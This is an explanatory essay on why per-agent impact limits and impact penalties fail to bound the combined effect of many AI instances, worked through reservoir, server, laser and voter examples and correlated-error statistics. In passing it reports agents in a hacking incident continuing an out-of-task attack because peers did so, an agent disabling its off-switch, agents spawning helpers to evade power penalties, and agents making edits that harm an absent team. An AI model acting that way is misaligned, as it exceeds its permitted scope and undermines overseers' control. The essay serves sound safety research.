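# The cumulative impact of many AI instances that each act within a small limit

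## The problem: small effects, many copies

An AI developer can try to make a system safe by keeping its effect on the world small. The developer might cap the money the system can spend or the number of requests it can send, or train it with a penalty for side effects. These per-agent impact limits apply to each running copy of a model separately. But companies run very large numbers of copies, and a million effects that are each too small to matter can add up to a large one. This cumulative effect can do serious harm even when every copy stays within its limit.

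### A reservoir and a million copies

Suppose a reservoir holds 10 billion litres of water, and streams add 20 million litres a day. A million nearby households each use an AI agent to water their garden, and all the agents are copies of one model. As a precaution, the model's developer limits each copy to drawing 100 litres a day from the reservoir.

Drawing 100 litres lowers the reservoir's surface by a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, and the streams replace the water in less than half a second. An engineer who tested a single copy for a year would correctly report that it does the reservoir no harm.

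The million copies together draw 100 million litres a day, 80 million more than the streams bring in. The water level falls eight centimetres a day, and the reservoir is dry after 125 days. By then each copy has taken 12,500 litres, about one part in 800,000 of what the reservoir held at the start, and none has malfunctioned or gone over its allowance.

The allowance of 100 litres would have been safe for 200,000 copies, because the streams can supply that many indefinitely. For a million copies the safe figure is 20 litres, and for ten million it is 2. The engineer therefore can't tell whether 100 litres is a safe limit by studying one copy, because that depends on how many other copies draw on the same water.

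In the reservoir example, people have four months to notice the problem, but a shared server can be overloaded immediately. If a public database's server can answer 50,000 requests a second and each copy sends one request every ten seconds, one copy uses a 500,000th of the server's capacity. A million copies send 100,000 requests a second, twice what the server can handle, so the queue grows by 50,000 requests every second.

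A real water company would probably see the level drop and close the valve. That would save the reservoir, but closing the valve is a response to the total drawn by all the copies. The limit on each copy would only have provided some extra time.

### What an instance is

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Using the model doesn't change them, so a company can use one set of weights to run many copies of the model at once. Each running copy is an instance, with its own task and its own context (the instructions, documents and messages it has taken in so far). People usually call an instance an agent when it works through many steps and takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages.

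On the hardware, one instance differs from the next mostly by a block of memory. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, describes this "KV cache" as a store that lets the model refer back to earlier text without recomputing it. Training, the expensive part, happens once. After that, running another instance takes memory for its cache and a share of the chip's time.

That cost has dropped quickly. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in the first round of the AgentPerf benchmark, NVIDIA's GB300 hardware ran 57.5 agents at a time per chip, compared with 1.4 on the older H200. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NVIDIA describes as representative of the models behind today's most capable agents. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in the comparison, and other models would give different figures. At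 57.5 agents per chip, the reservoir's million instances would need about 17,400 chips. At the benchmark's 61,400 agents per megawatt, they would draw around 16 megawatts, a small part of what a large AI data centre uses.

Instances with the same weights and similar instructions are more likely to make the same choice in the same situation, a condition that researchers call monoculture. A million human gardeners would water at different hours, and some would forget. Instances also share a developer's errors, so if the developer writes 100 litres where 20 was needed, the mistake is repeated in a million gardens. A correction can reach all the instances just as fast, and in this respect they are easier to manage than a population of people.

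### How many instances there are

The public figures measure different things (users, hours, text, hardware), and none of them is a count of instances. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. CTV News reported the company's announcement that its models also reach more than two million businesses. A weekly user may have only one short conversation, so a billion weekly users means far fewer than a billion instances at any given moment.

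Downing (2026) reported in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, attributed 7.3 trillion tokens to agents and 1.4 trillion to humans. (A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) The gap overstates how much more agents do, since much of their count comes from rereading text they have already processed. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees in that position can't be counted on to notice the combined effect of their own agents, and even less the combined effect of everyone's.

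Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of users in a 30-day sample of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran only one or two agents at a time. The sample covers a single tool, and heavy users of other tools may behave differently. But the finding fits the reservoir case rather well, because a very large population of instances can arise without anyone launching a swarm, when many people each start one or two agents for their own reasons and can't see what the others are running.

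For the number that could run at once, researchers work from hardware:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Instances at once |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's hardware in 2025, in human-equivalent workers | tens of millions |
| Li and Bye | all AI chips produced 2025–2027, most capable models | tens to hundreds of millions |
| Li and Bye | the same chips, running a cheaper model | about 1.9 billion |
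| AI 2027 | one leading company at the end of 2027, on 6% of its computing power | about 1 million, at 50 times human speed |

The estimate for a single laboratory comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025). The estimate is rough, and its "digital workers" could substitute for people only on a narrow set of tasks. It also counts workers' worth of output rather than running sessions.

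Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, do count sessions. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, to work out how many GB300-class chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Their result covers the whole industry and assumes that all of the hardware serves agents, although delays in building data centres could keep some of it out of use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, therefore treats the figure of nearly two billion as an upper bound. The last row, from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, is a forecast about systems far more capable than today's and is the most speculative of the four.

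The estimates show that one company's hardware could now plausibly run a million instances, but not that a million will ever draw on one reservoir. For any particular harm, the number that matters is how many instances affect the same resource, which is usually a small part of the world total.

The number of copies is also growing. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Suppose the developer had correctly counted 200,000 copies and set the limit at exactly 100 litres. If the number of copies then grew as fast as the capacity to run them, there would be 920,000 a year later, and they would empty the reservoir in under five months, even though the model and the limit had not changed.

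### Why people want a limit on each agent

The case for per-agent limits starts with how hard it is to specify a good outcome. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, illustrates this with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted brooms multiply and keep filling a cauldron long after it is full. His instruction left out nearly everything he cared about. One remedy is to list the things an AI must not disturb, but deciding what belongs on the list depends on human values, which are complicated and easy to get wrong. A list also covers only the dangers people foresaw, so it can fail when the AI gains the ability to affect something new.

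A limit on impact is meant to avoid the need to list everything an agent should leave alone. An agent that disturbs as little as possible should mostly spare the things people forgot to mention. Arbital's example is an AI told to paint all cars pink. A low-impact agent would paint the cars and stop, and would avoid methods such as self-replicating machinery that keeps replicating after the last car is painted. The hope is that "have few side effects" is a simpler idea than "have no bad side effects", and therefore easier to train. This is only a hope so far because, according to Arbital, nobody had found a compact definition of low impact that holds up.

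Any such definition needs a baseline, which is the imagined course of events against which the agent's impact is measured. A common choice is the world in which the agent does nothing or was never switched on. The impact is then the distance between that world and the actual one, and the mathematics of impact penalties is largely about how to measure that distance. In the reservoir case, if any one of the million copies had never been switched on, the reservoir would have run dry only about 13.5 seconds later. By this baseline, that delay is each copy's whole impact on the date.

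Another, more everyday reason for wanting limits is that small effects seem safe. If an agent can spend only ten dollars, its worst mistake costs ten dollars, and someone can correct it before the next one. This reasoning is good for one agent, but it applies to a million only if someone also checks that ten million dollars of mistakes, perhaps all made on the same afternoon, would be tolerable.

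Two agents can defeat an impact measure built for one, a problem already noted in the literature on low impact. Arbital, which credits the observation to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes two AI systems that share a task, where each would take over the whole job if the other stopped. Each can reason that the outcome would be nearly the same without it, so each scores its own impact as almost zero, even though together they change a great deal. The reservoir problem arises without any such substitution, since no household's agent waters the neighbour's garden and each copy really does take a trivial amount of water.

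### The question

If every instance keeps its limit, what does that guarantee about the total?

If a limit allows each of *N* instances an effect of at most *ε*, and the effects simply add, the total can't exceed *N* × *ε*. But the limit doesn't control *N*, so this bound can be too high to be useful. In the reservoir example, it is 100 million litres a day. Effects also don't always simply add. For instance, software often resends requests that fail because a server is overloaded, and the load each instance causes then depends on what the others are doing.

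Collusion is a related problem with a different remedy. Collusion requires agents to coordinate, either by exchanging messages or through a tacit understanding. The copies at the reservoir don't communicate with each other, so monitoring their communications would not reveal the problem.

No single agent is behaving badly either. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that rare failures accumulate at scale. With one failure per million instance-days, a million instances produce about one failure a day. Better training would lower that number, but at the reservoir the failure rate is already zero. Großmann also cites a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which agents recognised that an attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".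 Those agents influenced one another, but each also acted outside its task, and a limit that held for each agent would have prevented the attack.

Misuse is different again, since it needs a person with a harmful purpose. The households want to water their gardens.

The remaining problem is close to a narrower point in Großmann's paper, that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that systems that each behave as intended can form a collective that causes harm. The paper also argues, far more broadly, that alignment is ill-defined and can't be solved in general. Even if that broader argument is wrong, the reservoir problem remains, because the example assumes that every copy does exactly what its developer intended.

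People outside AI have long dealt with versions of this problem. Environmental regulators have found that approving a hundred small building projects, each with a negligible effect on a wetland, can destroy the wetland. Economists study the problem in commons, which are shared resources where each person's use leaves less for the others. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain from the cow but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass. In finance, a bank acts prudently when it sells a falling asset to protect itself, but if all the banks holding that asset sell at once, the price collapses and they can fail together.

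## What a per-agent limit measures and what it misses

The problems in wetlands, pastures and banking all start with a rule that works well for one actor. The closest equivalent in AI research is the impact penalty, which lowers an AI's score in proportion to how much it changes the world. Researchers have worked out several versions in detail, nearly all for an AI acting alone.

### The basic scheme

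Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote down the form that later proposals mostly follow. The AI maximises

*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* is success at the task, such as filtering spam, *R* is how much the AI has changed the world, and *μ* is the weight given to that change. If *u* could grow without limit, the AI might accept any amount of impact to increase it. The paper therefore puts an upper bound on *u* but not on *R*.

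Those two choices turn the penalty into a limit. Suppose *u* runs from 0 to 1, *μ* is 1,000 and doing nothing scores 0. Any action with an *R* above 0.001 then scores worse than doing nothing, however well it completes the task, so the AI won't take it. Here, 0.001 is the *ε* in the bound *N* × *ε*.

Choosing a safe *μ* is hard. One could start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one step down might take the AI straight from useless to dangerous. In a later review, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that people could leave the safe range without noticing, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they don't. Like the engineer's test at the reservoir, a test of one AI also can't show how many copies a setting is safe for.

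The penalty also needs a baseline, and Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI is never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine that the AI turns on only if a signal gets through a wire that passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas. The signal almost always arrives (event *X*), but there is a tiny chance that it doesn't (event ¬*X*). The AI can then compare its forecasts of the future given *X* and given ¬*X*. The more they differ, the greater its impact.

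Taken literally, this comparison gives every action an enormous impact. Switching on a machine moves atoms, which move other atoms, until eventually no particle is where it would have been. The paper offers several ways to ignore such differences, two of which matter most here.

One is coarse-graining. The designers describe the world by a very long list of variables, perhaps billions of them, and treat two worlds as the same if all the variables match. The paper's examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* stands for one combination of values, then

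*R* = the largest value of |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)| over all combinations *V*

The AI only has to estimate how its actions would affect the variables on the list, so nobody needs to measure the brightness of the South Pole, or even care about it. The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing something on a list that long and varied. The list has to exclude variables that would reveal whether the AI was on, such as its own electricity use. The paper suggests using the electricity consumption of a whole county instead, because one AI's share would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. The combined share of a million AIs might be large enough to detect.

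The other method is detectability. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, Armstrong and Levinstein argue, that person probably had very little impact. To apply this to an AI, they imagine an ideal observer who receives a random sample of all the evidence available at some later date, say fifty years on. They ask what share of the evidence the observer needs before it is, on average, ten times as likely with the AI on as with it off, or the reverse. An AI that reorganised the planet would show up in a very small sample. (The paper uses the letter *R* for the share itself. Since a larger share means less impact, the scale has to be reversed before it can serve as a penalty.)

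### Choosing the baseline

Other researchers have tried different baselines, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed how much the choice affects an agent's behaviour. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. An agent with this baseline is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, so it can improve its score by preventing them. In one of the paper's test environments, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Nothing can restore the sushi once the customer has eaten it, so the agent takes it off the belt. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports similar behaviour in a simulated world where new patterns keep appearing. The penalty led agents to destroy the new patterns and bring the world closer to its original state.

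An inaction baseline compares the actual world with one where the agent did nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

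A stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline works poorly for tasks that are dangerous to interrupt. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing would cause a crash.

These problems all concern one agent, but their solutions matter for a large population. A starting-state baseline would penalize each household's agent for the entire fall in the reservoir's water level, including the water its neighbours took. That would be unfair and would give the agent a reason to interfere with the neighbours, but the penalty would include the total. Both inaction baselines subtract the neighbours' water because the neighbours would have drawn it anyway. This is the same correction that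 makes the agent leave the sushi alone, and it also removes the total from the penalty.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues also proposed a new way to measure the distance from the baseline. Their measure, relative reachability, is based on the states of the world that the agent could still bring about. Let reach(*x*, *s*) be 1 if the agent can get from state *x* to state *s* and 0 if it can't. (The full version also gives partial credit, which shrinks as the number of steps grows.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states:

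*d* = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(reach(baseline, *s*) − reach(current, *s*), 0)

A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states if we ignore where the agent stands. The agent can reach all four while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, so the penalty is 2/4. Breaking both puts three out of reach, so the penalty is 3/4. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, so after breaking the first, the agent had no reason to avoid breaking more.

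Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its real task. Let *Qᵢ*(*a*) be the score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing,

penalty(*a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(∅)|

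The agent divides this by its total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, Σ *Qᵢ*(∅), multiplies the result by a weight *λ* and subtracts it from the reward for its task. Spilling paint in a factory, for example, lowers the score attainable on every goal that needs a clean floor. The designers don't have to know which goals matter. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated reward functions prevented most of the side effects they tested for, and that five were enough in one environment.

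The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off-switch gains ability. Turner and colleagues use this case to show that the penalty can be too small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth one point per step, and each later step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. An agent that disables the switch can expect 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch in time and expect 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. Turner and colleagues fix this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice. An agent that waits is then shut down in the simulation, so the penalty reflects the full difference.

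Both measures depend on what one agent can do. Naiff and Goel describe a resulting loophole, which they credit to Armstrong. An agent penalized for becoming more powerful may be able to build a second agent and let that one become powerful instead, because the penalty covers only the first agent's abilities. Penalties on lost abilities, such as relative reachability, don't have this weakness. For a model whose instances can launch more instances, the loophole means the number of agents may not be fixed when the developer sets the limit.

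### When small impacts add up

With *ε* at 0.001, a thousand agents can have a total impact of 1 even if every agent obeys its limit. If each one adds a 0.1% chance of some accident, the probability that the accident happens at least once is 63% if the chances are independent and 100% if they are mutually exclusive.

The reservoir gives the same result under either of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures. Suppose one of the coarse-grained variables is the water level to the nearest centimetre. A copy's daily 100 litres lowers the surface by a hundred-thousandth of a centimetre, so it has about one chance in 100,000 of changing the recorded figure, a hundredth of the allowed 0.001. After allowing for the streams, a million copies lower the level by eight centimetres a day, which is certain to change the recorded figure.

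Suppose that rain and evaporation change the volume each day by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of a million litres. An observer would need more than 600,000 years of daily readings to detect one copy's 100 litres at the paper's tenfold ratio, but only one reading to detect the effect of a million copies. It is therefore fair to say that nobody could detect one copy's impact, but that is a poor reason to ignore it. The argument that undetectable impacts can be ignored has also been popular outside AI, for instance in Dutch disputes over pollution deposits too small to detect.

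Armstrong and Levinstein did consider small causes with large effects. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently as a result, and decides the election. They argue that the breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung an election that close and nobody could have predicted that this one would. A sensible measure would count only the changes that someone could predict.

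That is reasonable for one breakfast. Suppose a million such voters are each equally likely to choose either candidate, and each has an AI that makes breakfast. Apricots raise a voter's chance of choosing the first candidate from 50% to 50.5%. A single AI's choice of apricots can change the result only if the other votes split about evenly, which has a probability of roughly 0.08%, so that choice raises the first candidate's chance of winning by about four in a million.

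If all million AIs serve apricots, the first candidate can expect 5,000 extra votes. The random variation in that candidate's total has a standard deviation of only 500 votes, so the extra votes make victory almost certain. The effect of the apricots grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Correlation between instances matters a great deal, because the effects would cancel if half the AIs served something that pushed voters the other way.

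### When harm takes two agents

In these examples, *N* × *ε* is at least an upper bound on the total. The bound can fail when agents produce an effect together. Armstrong and Levinstein give a good example, though they meant it as a way to get useful work from low-impact AIs.

An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to aim a laser to deflect it. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help, because saving the planet is a large impact. So the designers build two AIs, Alice to output the correct *x*-coordinate for the laser and Bob to output the correct *y*-coordinate. They make each AI indifferent, or nearly so, to what happens in worlds where the other is on. Alice's objective therefore covers only worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses for lack of a *y*-coordinate, so outputting the correct *x* has almost no impact. The same applies to Bob. In reality both AIs are on,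 both coordinates are correct, and the laser hits the asteroid.

Suppose each coordinate has a million possible values and a random guess replaces any coordinate that is missing. With both AIs off, the chance of a hit is one in a trillion. With only Alice on, it is one in a million. Alice's impact, measured with Bob off, is thus about 0.000001, and so is Bob's. The two impacts sum to 0.000002, but running both AIs raises the chance of a hit to 1, an effect about 500,000 times as large as that sum.

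The designers in this story wanted to hit the asteroid, but two agents could also produce the two halves of something harmful, with neither half seeming significant on its own. An engineer who tested each agent with the other switched off would pass both.

### When the harm would happen anyway

One alternative is to measure each AI's impact with the others switched on. Alice's impact would then be nearly 1, since Bob's correct coordinate is useless without hers. This measure fails when the other agents are enough to cause the harm by themselves, which philosophers call overdetermination.

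The voter example shows how quickly an agent's measured impact can disappear. Once the other 999,999 AIs are serving apricots, the election is almost certainly decided, and the chance that the last AI's breakfast changes the result falls from four in a million to less than one in a trillion trillion. Each of the million AIs can make this calculation about itself and get the same answer, even though together they decided the election.

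The overloaded database from the previous section is a simpler case. Its server can handle requests from 500,000 copies, and a million are running. The server would still be overloaded if any one copy stopped, or even if 499,999 did. So as long as the others keep running, each copy's impact on whether the server fails is exactly zero.

With the others off, it is zero as well, because a single copy uses only a tiny fraction of the server's capacity. The server thus defeats both ways of testing a copy:

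| Case | One agent's impact, others off | One agent's impact, others on | Impact of all the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, a million copies | 100 litres a day | 100 litres a day | 100 million litres a day |
| Laser, both coordinates needed | almost none | a hit | a hit |
| Two AIs, each ready to do the whole job if the other stops | the whole job | almost none | the whole job |
| Server, overloaded by more than 500,000 copies | no overload | no overload | an overload |

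The reservoir is the only case where adding up the individual figures gives the right total, because the limit there applies to litres drawn, and litres add. A limit on requests to the server would work for the same reason. The total goes wrong when each copy is measured by the difference it makes to an outcome, such as whether the server fails. In this respect, a crude cap on water or requests is more useful than a sophisticated impact measure, because someone who knows the number of copies can multiply it by the cap to get the maximum total.

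An inaction baseline is meant to produce these zeros. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising an agent for changes that would happen without it. That is right in the sushi example, and also when an agent can't prevent a harm that unrelated people are about to cause. But it is wrong when the harm would come from a million copies of the agent making the same calculation.

### Making AIs indifferent to one another

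Armstrong and Levinstein saw part of this problem. They warn that a series of low-impact AIs could, "through their individual decisions", have a large impact even though none of them does so alone. They say designers can address this by making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others, but they call that a patch for one particular issue and say a proof that no further issues remain would be much more valuable.

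The patch does remove one danger, which is that an AI could do half of a large, forbidden change it would benefit from and leave the other half for another AI to finish. If the first AI's objective ignores every world in which the other AI is on, then nobody finishes the change in the worlds that count, so the first AI gains nothing by starting it.

However, the same method lets Alice and Bob hit the asteroid. Each has almost no impact in the worlds its objective covers, and the large effect occurs in the world neither objective covers. Whether that effect is a rescue or a disaster depends on the tasks the designers gave the two AIs and on whether anyone noticed how their outputs fit together.

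Making each agent indifferent to the other copies doesn't limit their combined impact either. A gardening agent that ignores the others draws its 100 litres from the reservoir, which would be harmless if it were alone, but the other 999,999 do the same. Indifference could even increase the total, since an agent that took the others into account might have a reason to draw less.

Armstrong and Levinstein point out another difficulty with the laser. If Alice and Bob are robots that can move around and see each other, each has to act as if the other were off while looking at evidence that it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to come up with complicated explanations, and say that their behaviour is likely to become undefined. Copies that could read the reservoir's gauge would have much the same problem, because an agent that must assume it is alone has no sensible explanation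 for why the gauge keeps falling.

### A budget for the whole group

In 2018 Alexander Turner, who was then developing attainable utility preservation, proposed a requirement that deals with combinations more directly. It came up in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Turner had asked critics for a terrible outcome that did not involve a large objective impact. Christiano's reply, which Turner later quoted in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, described a world that AI changes faster and faster, until people depend on AI to get anything done and no longer understand where things are going. Christiano thought events were more likely to go wrong gradually, over months or years, than to end suddenly because one AI had an unexpectedly large impact. He also asked in what sense such a world would involve more impact than the one people wanted, since they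 also want AI to help with large problems.

Turner answered that a solution to low impact would keep any single agent from pushing the world very far in a given direction, which might slow the whole process down. Turner added that, under a good definition, the combined impact of several such agents interacting should not exceed the sum of their individual budgets.

If this requirement held, *N* × *ε* would be a reliable upper bound. The laser example violates it by a factor of 500,000. The server example also violates it, because the individual impacts sum to zero but the joint impact is an overload.

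Under relative reachability, agents' penalties can add up to far less than their joint impact, even when each agent damages something different. If 20 agents each break one of 20 vases, only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible states is still reachable. If one agent had done nothing, two states would be reachable, so that agent's penalty is the loss of one state in a million. The 20 penalties sum to about 0.00002, while the joint impact, measured against a room of intact vases, is 0.999999. The stepwise baseline does better if the agents act in turn, because the penalties are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to the joint impact. But the twentieth agent's penalty is only about a millionth, which gives it little reason to avoid breaking its vase.

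Attainable utility preservation handles the vases better. If each auxiliary goal assigns every state a random reward between 0 and 1, the best reward among *n* reachable states averages *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from two reachable states to one therefore lowers that average by 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The 20 agents' impacts sum to about 3.3, well above their joint impact of about 1/2. But the formula doesn't protect against joint production in general. Alice's coordinate would barely change the score for an auxiliary goal of deflecting the asteroid if that score is calculated with Bob off.

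Even if a measure always met Turner's requirement, the sum of many agents' budgets might not be safe. The requirement only rules out unpleasant surprises from combining agents. The reservoir example already meets it, since the copies' shares simply add up. Meeting the requirement also wouldn't fully address Christiano's scenario, which doesn't depend on surprising combinations. A great many agents could each use a modest budget on something useful and still change the world faster than people can follow.

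### Penalties designed for several agents

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing work had studied the side effects of a single agent, and it listed the case of several agents as an open question. There has been some progress since, but little of it concerns cumulative harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Their penalty adds up the concerns of many evaluators, but all of them watch a single agent. Großmann cautions that penalties for side effects can work in controlled settings but are much harder to implement in open social ones.

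*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) addresses the problem most directly. It considers robots that do no harm, or almost none, when they work alone. In one example, warehouse robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot causes no problem, but several at once block the way for human workers.

A central monitor calculates a penalty for the robots' joint behaviour and divides it among them. For each robot, it works out how low the joint penalty could have been if that robot alone had acted differently, for instance by carrying a smaller shelf. A robot's share grows with the reduction it could have achieved. The monitor then rescales the shares so they add up to the whole penalty.

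Suppose three robots incur a joint penalty of 10, which is also the highest possible. Two of them could each have reduced it to 4, and the third could not have changed it. The paper's formula first gives each robot half of the maximum penalty plus half of the reduction it could have made, or 8, 8 and 5. Rescaled to total 10, the shares are about 3.8, 3.8 and 2.4. The formula gives even the third robot a share, which may seem harsh but prevents overdetermination from reducing every share to zero. If no robot could have reduced the penalty alone, all three shares would be equal.

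In a test with two real robots on a delivery task, the robots spent 40.3% of the time in states with side effects when they ignored those effects. A method that penalized each robot only for the difference it made by itself reduced this to 38.9%, a change well within the variation between runs. A version of the blame method that had also learned to predict penalties in new situations reduced it to 10.3%. The comparison supports the argument against judging agents one at a time, though two robots are a very small population.

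The method needs a monitor that can observe all the robots, and a definition of harmful joint effects that is either given in advance or learned from people. A warehouse owner can provide both, but for a million households, someone would first have to measure all the copies jointly. The simulations, which went up to 100 agents, also used a penalty that levels off as more robots contribute to the harm. This penalty suits a corridor, where an eleventh robot hardly matters once ten are blocking it. At the reservoir, each additional copy matters more as the total approaches what the streams can supply, and the paper didn't test that kind of harm.

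The most recent evidence comes from language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had two agents work on separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent could edit only its own files and was supposed to send any other change to a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often edited their own files to help the other agent, which the paper calls doing a favour. Some tasks were traps, in which the obvious edit would break an absent third team's software, although a safe edit was always possible. Across four models, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks harmed the absent team.

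The researchers then tried a penalty for harmful favours, using one OpenAI model on 200 trap tasks per condition. The share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and their number halved, from about 68 to 34. But the agents also did fewer favours overall, and the success rate of those that needed help dropped from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling the agents which earlier edit had broken something worked about as well without lowering the success rate. The harmful share fell to 20.7%, and the agents did more favours than before.

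So language-model agents respond to a penalty for harming outsiders, though much of the harm remains. But in this experiment the harm came from a single edit, and an agent could have recognised the danger by checking it. Choudhury and colleagues also describe an idealised safeguard, which they didn't test. It would allow a favour only after a reliable check had shown that the edit, applied alone, harmed nobody except possibly the agent it was meant to help. At the reservoir, each copy's 100 litres would pass that check.

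## How small effects combine

Checking one copy at a time does not show how the effects of many copies combine. A million errors of one litre can add up to a million litres if they all go in the same direction, or almost cancel out if they don't. The harm also depends on what is affected, since a million litres can be a harmless loss for a large reservoir while a million requests at once can bring down a server.

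### Shared bias and random error

Suppose the developer has corrected the reservoir allowance to 20 litres, which is safe for a million copies, but the copies don't measure water perfectly. Perhaps the model slightly overestimates how much water a dry lawn needs. Every copy then draws a little too much every day, and this common error is a shared bias. If the bias is *m* per copy, the total is off by

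*Nm*

A bias of one litre therefore costs the reservoir a million litres a day.

Random errors mostly cancel. Suppose one copy's error has a standard deviation of *σ*, which is roughly its typical size. If the errors of *N* copies are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to *Nσ*², so the total has a standard deviation of *σ*√*N*. With *σ* at one litre, a million copies miss their combined target by about 1,000 litres. A shared bias of one millilitre per copy would also shift the total by 1,000 litres. An engineer watching one copy would need about four million daily readings, taken over 11,000 years, to detect that bias.

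Errors are only partly independent when something affects many copies together, such as a misleading weather forecast. The correlation *ρ* measures how much they have in common. To see its effect, split each copy's error into a shared part with variance *ρσ*² and a private part with variance (1 − *ρ*)*σ*². The shared part is the same for all the copies, so it is multiplied by *N* and contributes *N*²*ρσ*² to the variance of the total. The private parts contribute *N*(1 − *ρ*)*σ*². Together they give

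variance of the total = *Nσ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

For a million copies with *σ* at one litre:

| Correlation *ρ* | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1,000 litres |
| 0.000001 | about 1,400 litres |
| 0.01 | about 100,000 litres |
| 1 (identical) | 1,000,000 litres |

A correlation of 0.01 is so small that someone comparing two copies day by day would need about 40,000 days to distinguish it from zero. Yet it makes the total a hundred times as variable. Nearly all of that variation comes from the shared part, since the private parts alone would produce only about 1,000 litres of variation.

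A shared random error is indistinguishable from a bias on a single day, but the two differ over time. A lasting bias of 0.1 litres per copy takes 10 million litres in 100 days. Shared errors of the same typical size add up to about 1 million litres if they change independently from day to day, because errors on some days offset errors on others.

### The effective number of decision-makers

Another way to express the correlation is to ask how many independent copies would have an average as variable as that of the real population. The average of *n* independent copies has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Dividing the variance of the total by *N*² gives the real population's figure, *σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*. The two are equal when

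*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

This is the effective number of decision-makers. For a million copies with a correlation of 0.01, it is about 100.

The million copies still draw 20 million litres a day, but that total varies as if 100 independent people each controlled 10,000 copies and any mistake one person made were repeated 10,000 times.

The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten members of one family yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. AI researchers now use it to estimate how much they gain by combining several models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), for example, ten AI judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

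As *Cognitive Cells* (2026) points out, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ* as the population grows. With a correlation of 0.01, it stays below 100 even for a billion copies. An engineer who tested a million copies for one day would therefore learn roughly as much about their average error as from testing 100 independent copies, and could easily mistake that day's shared error for a permanent one.

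### Thresholds

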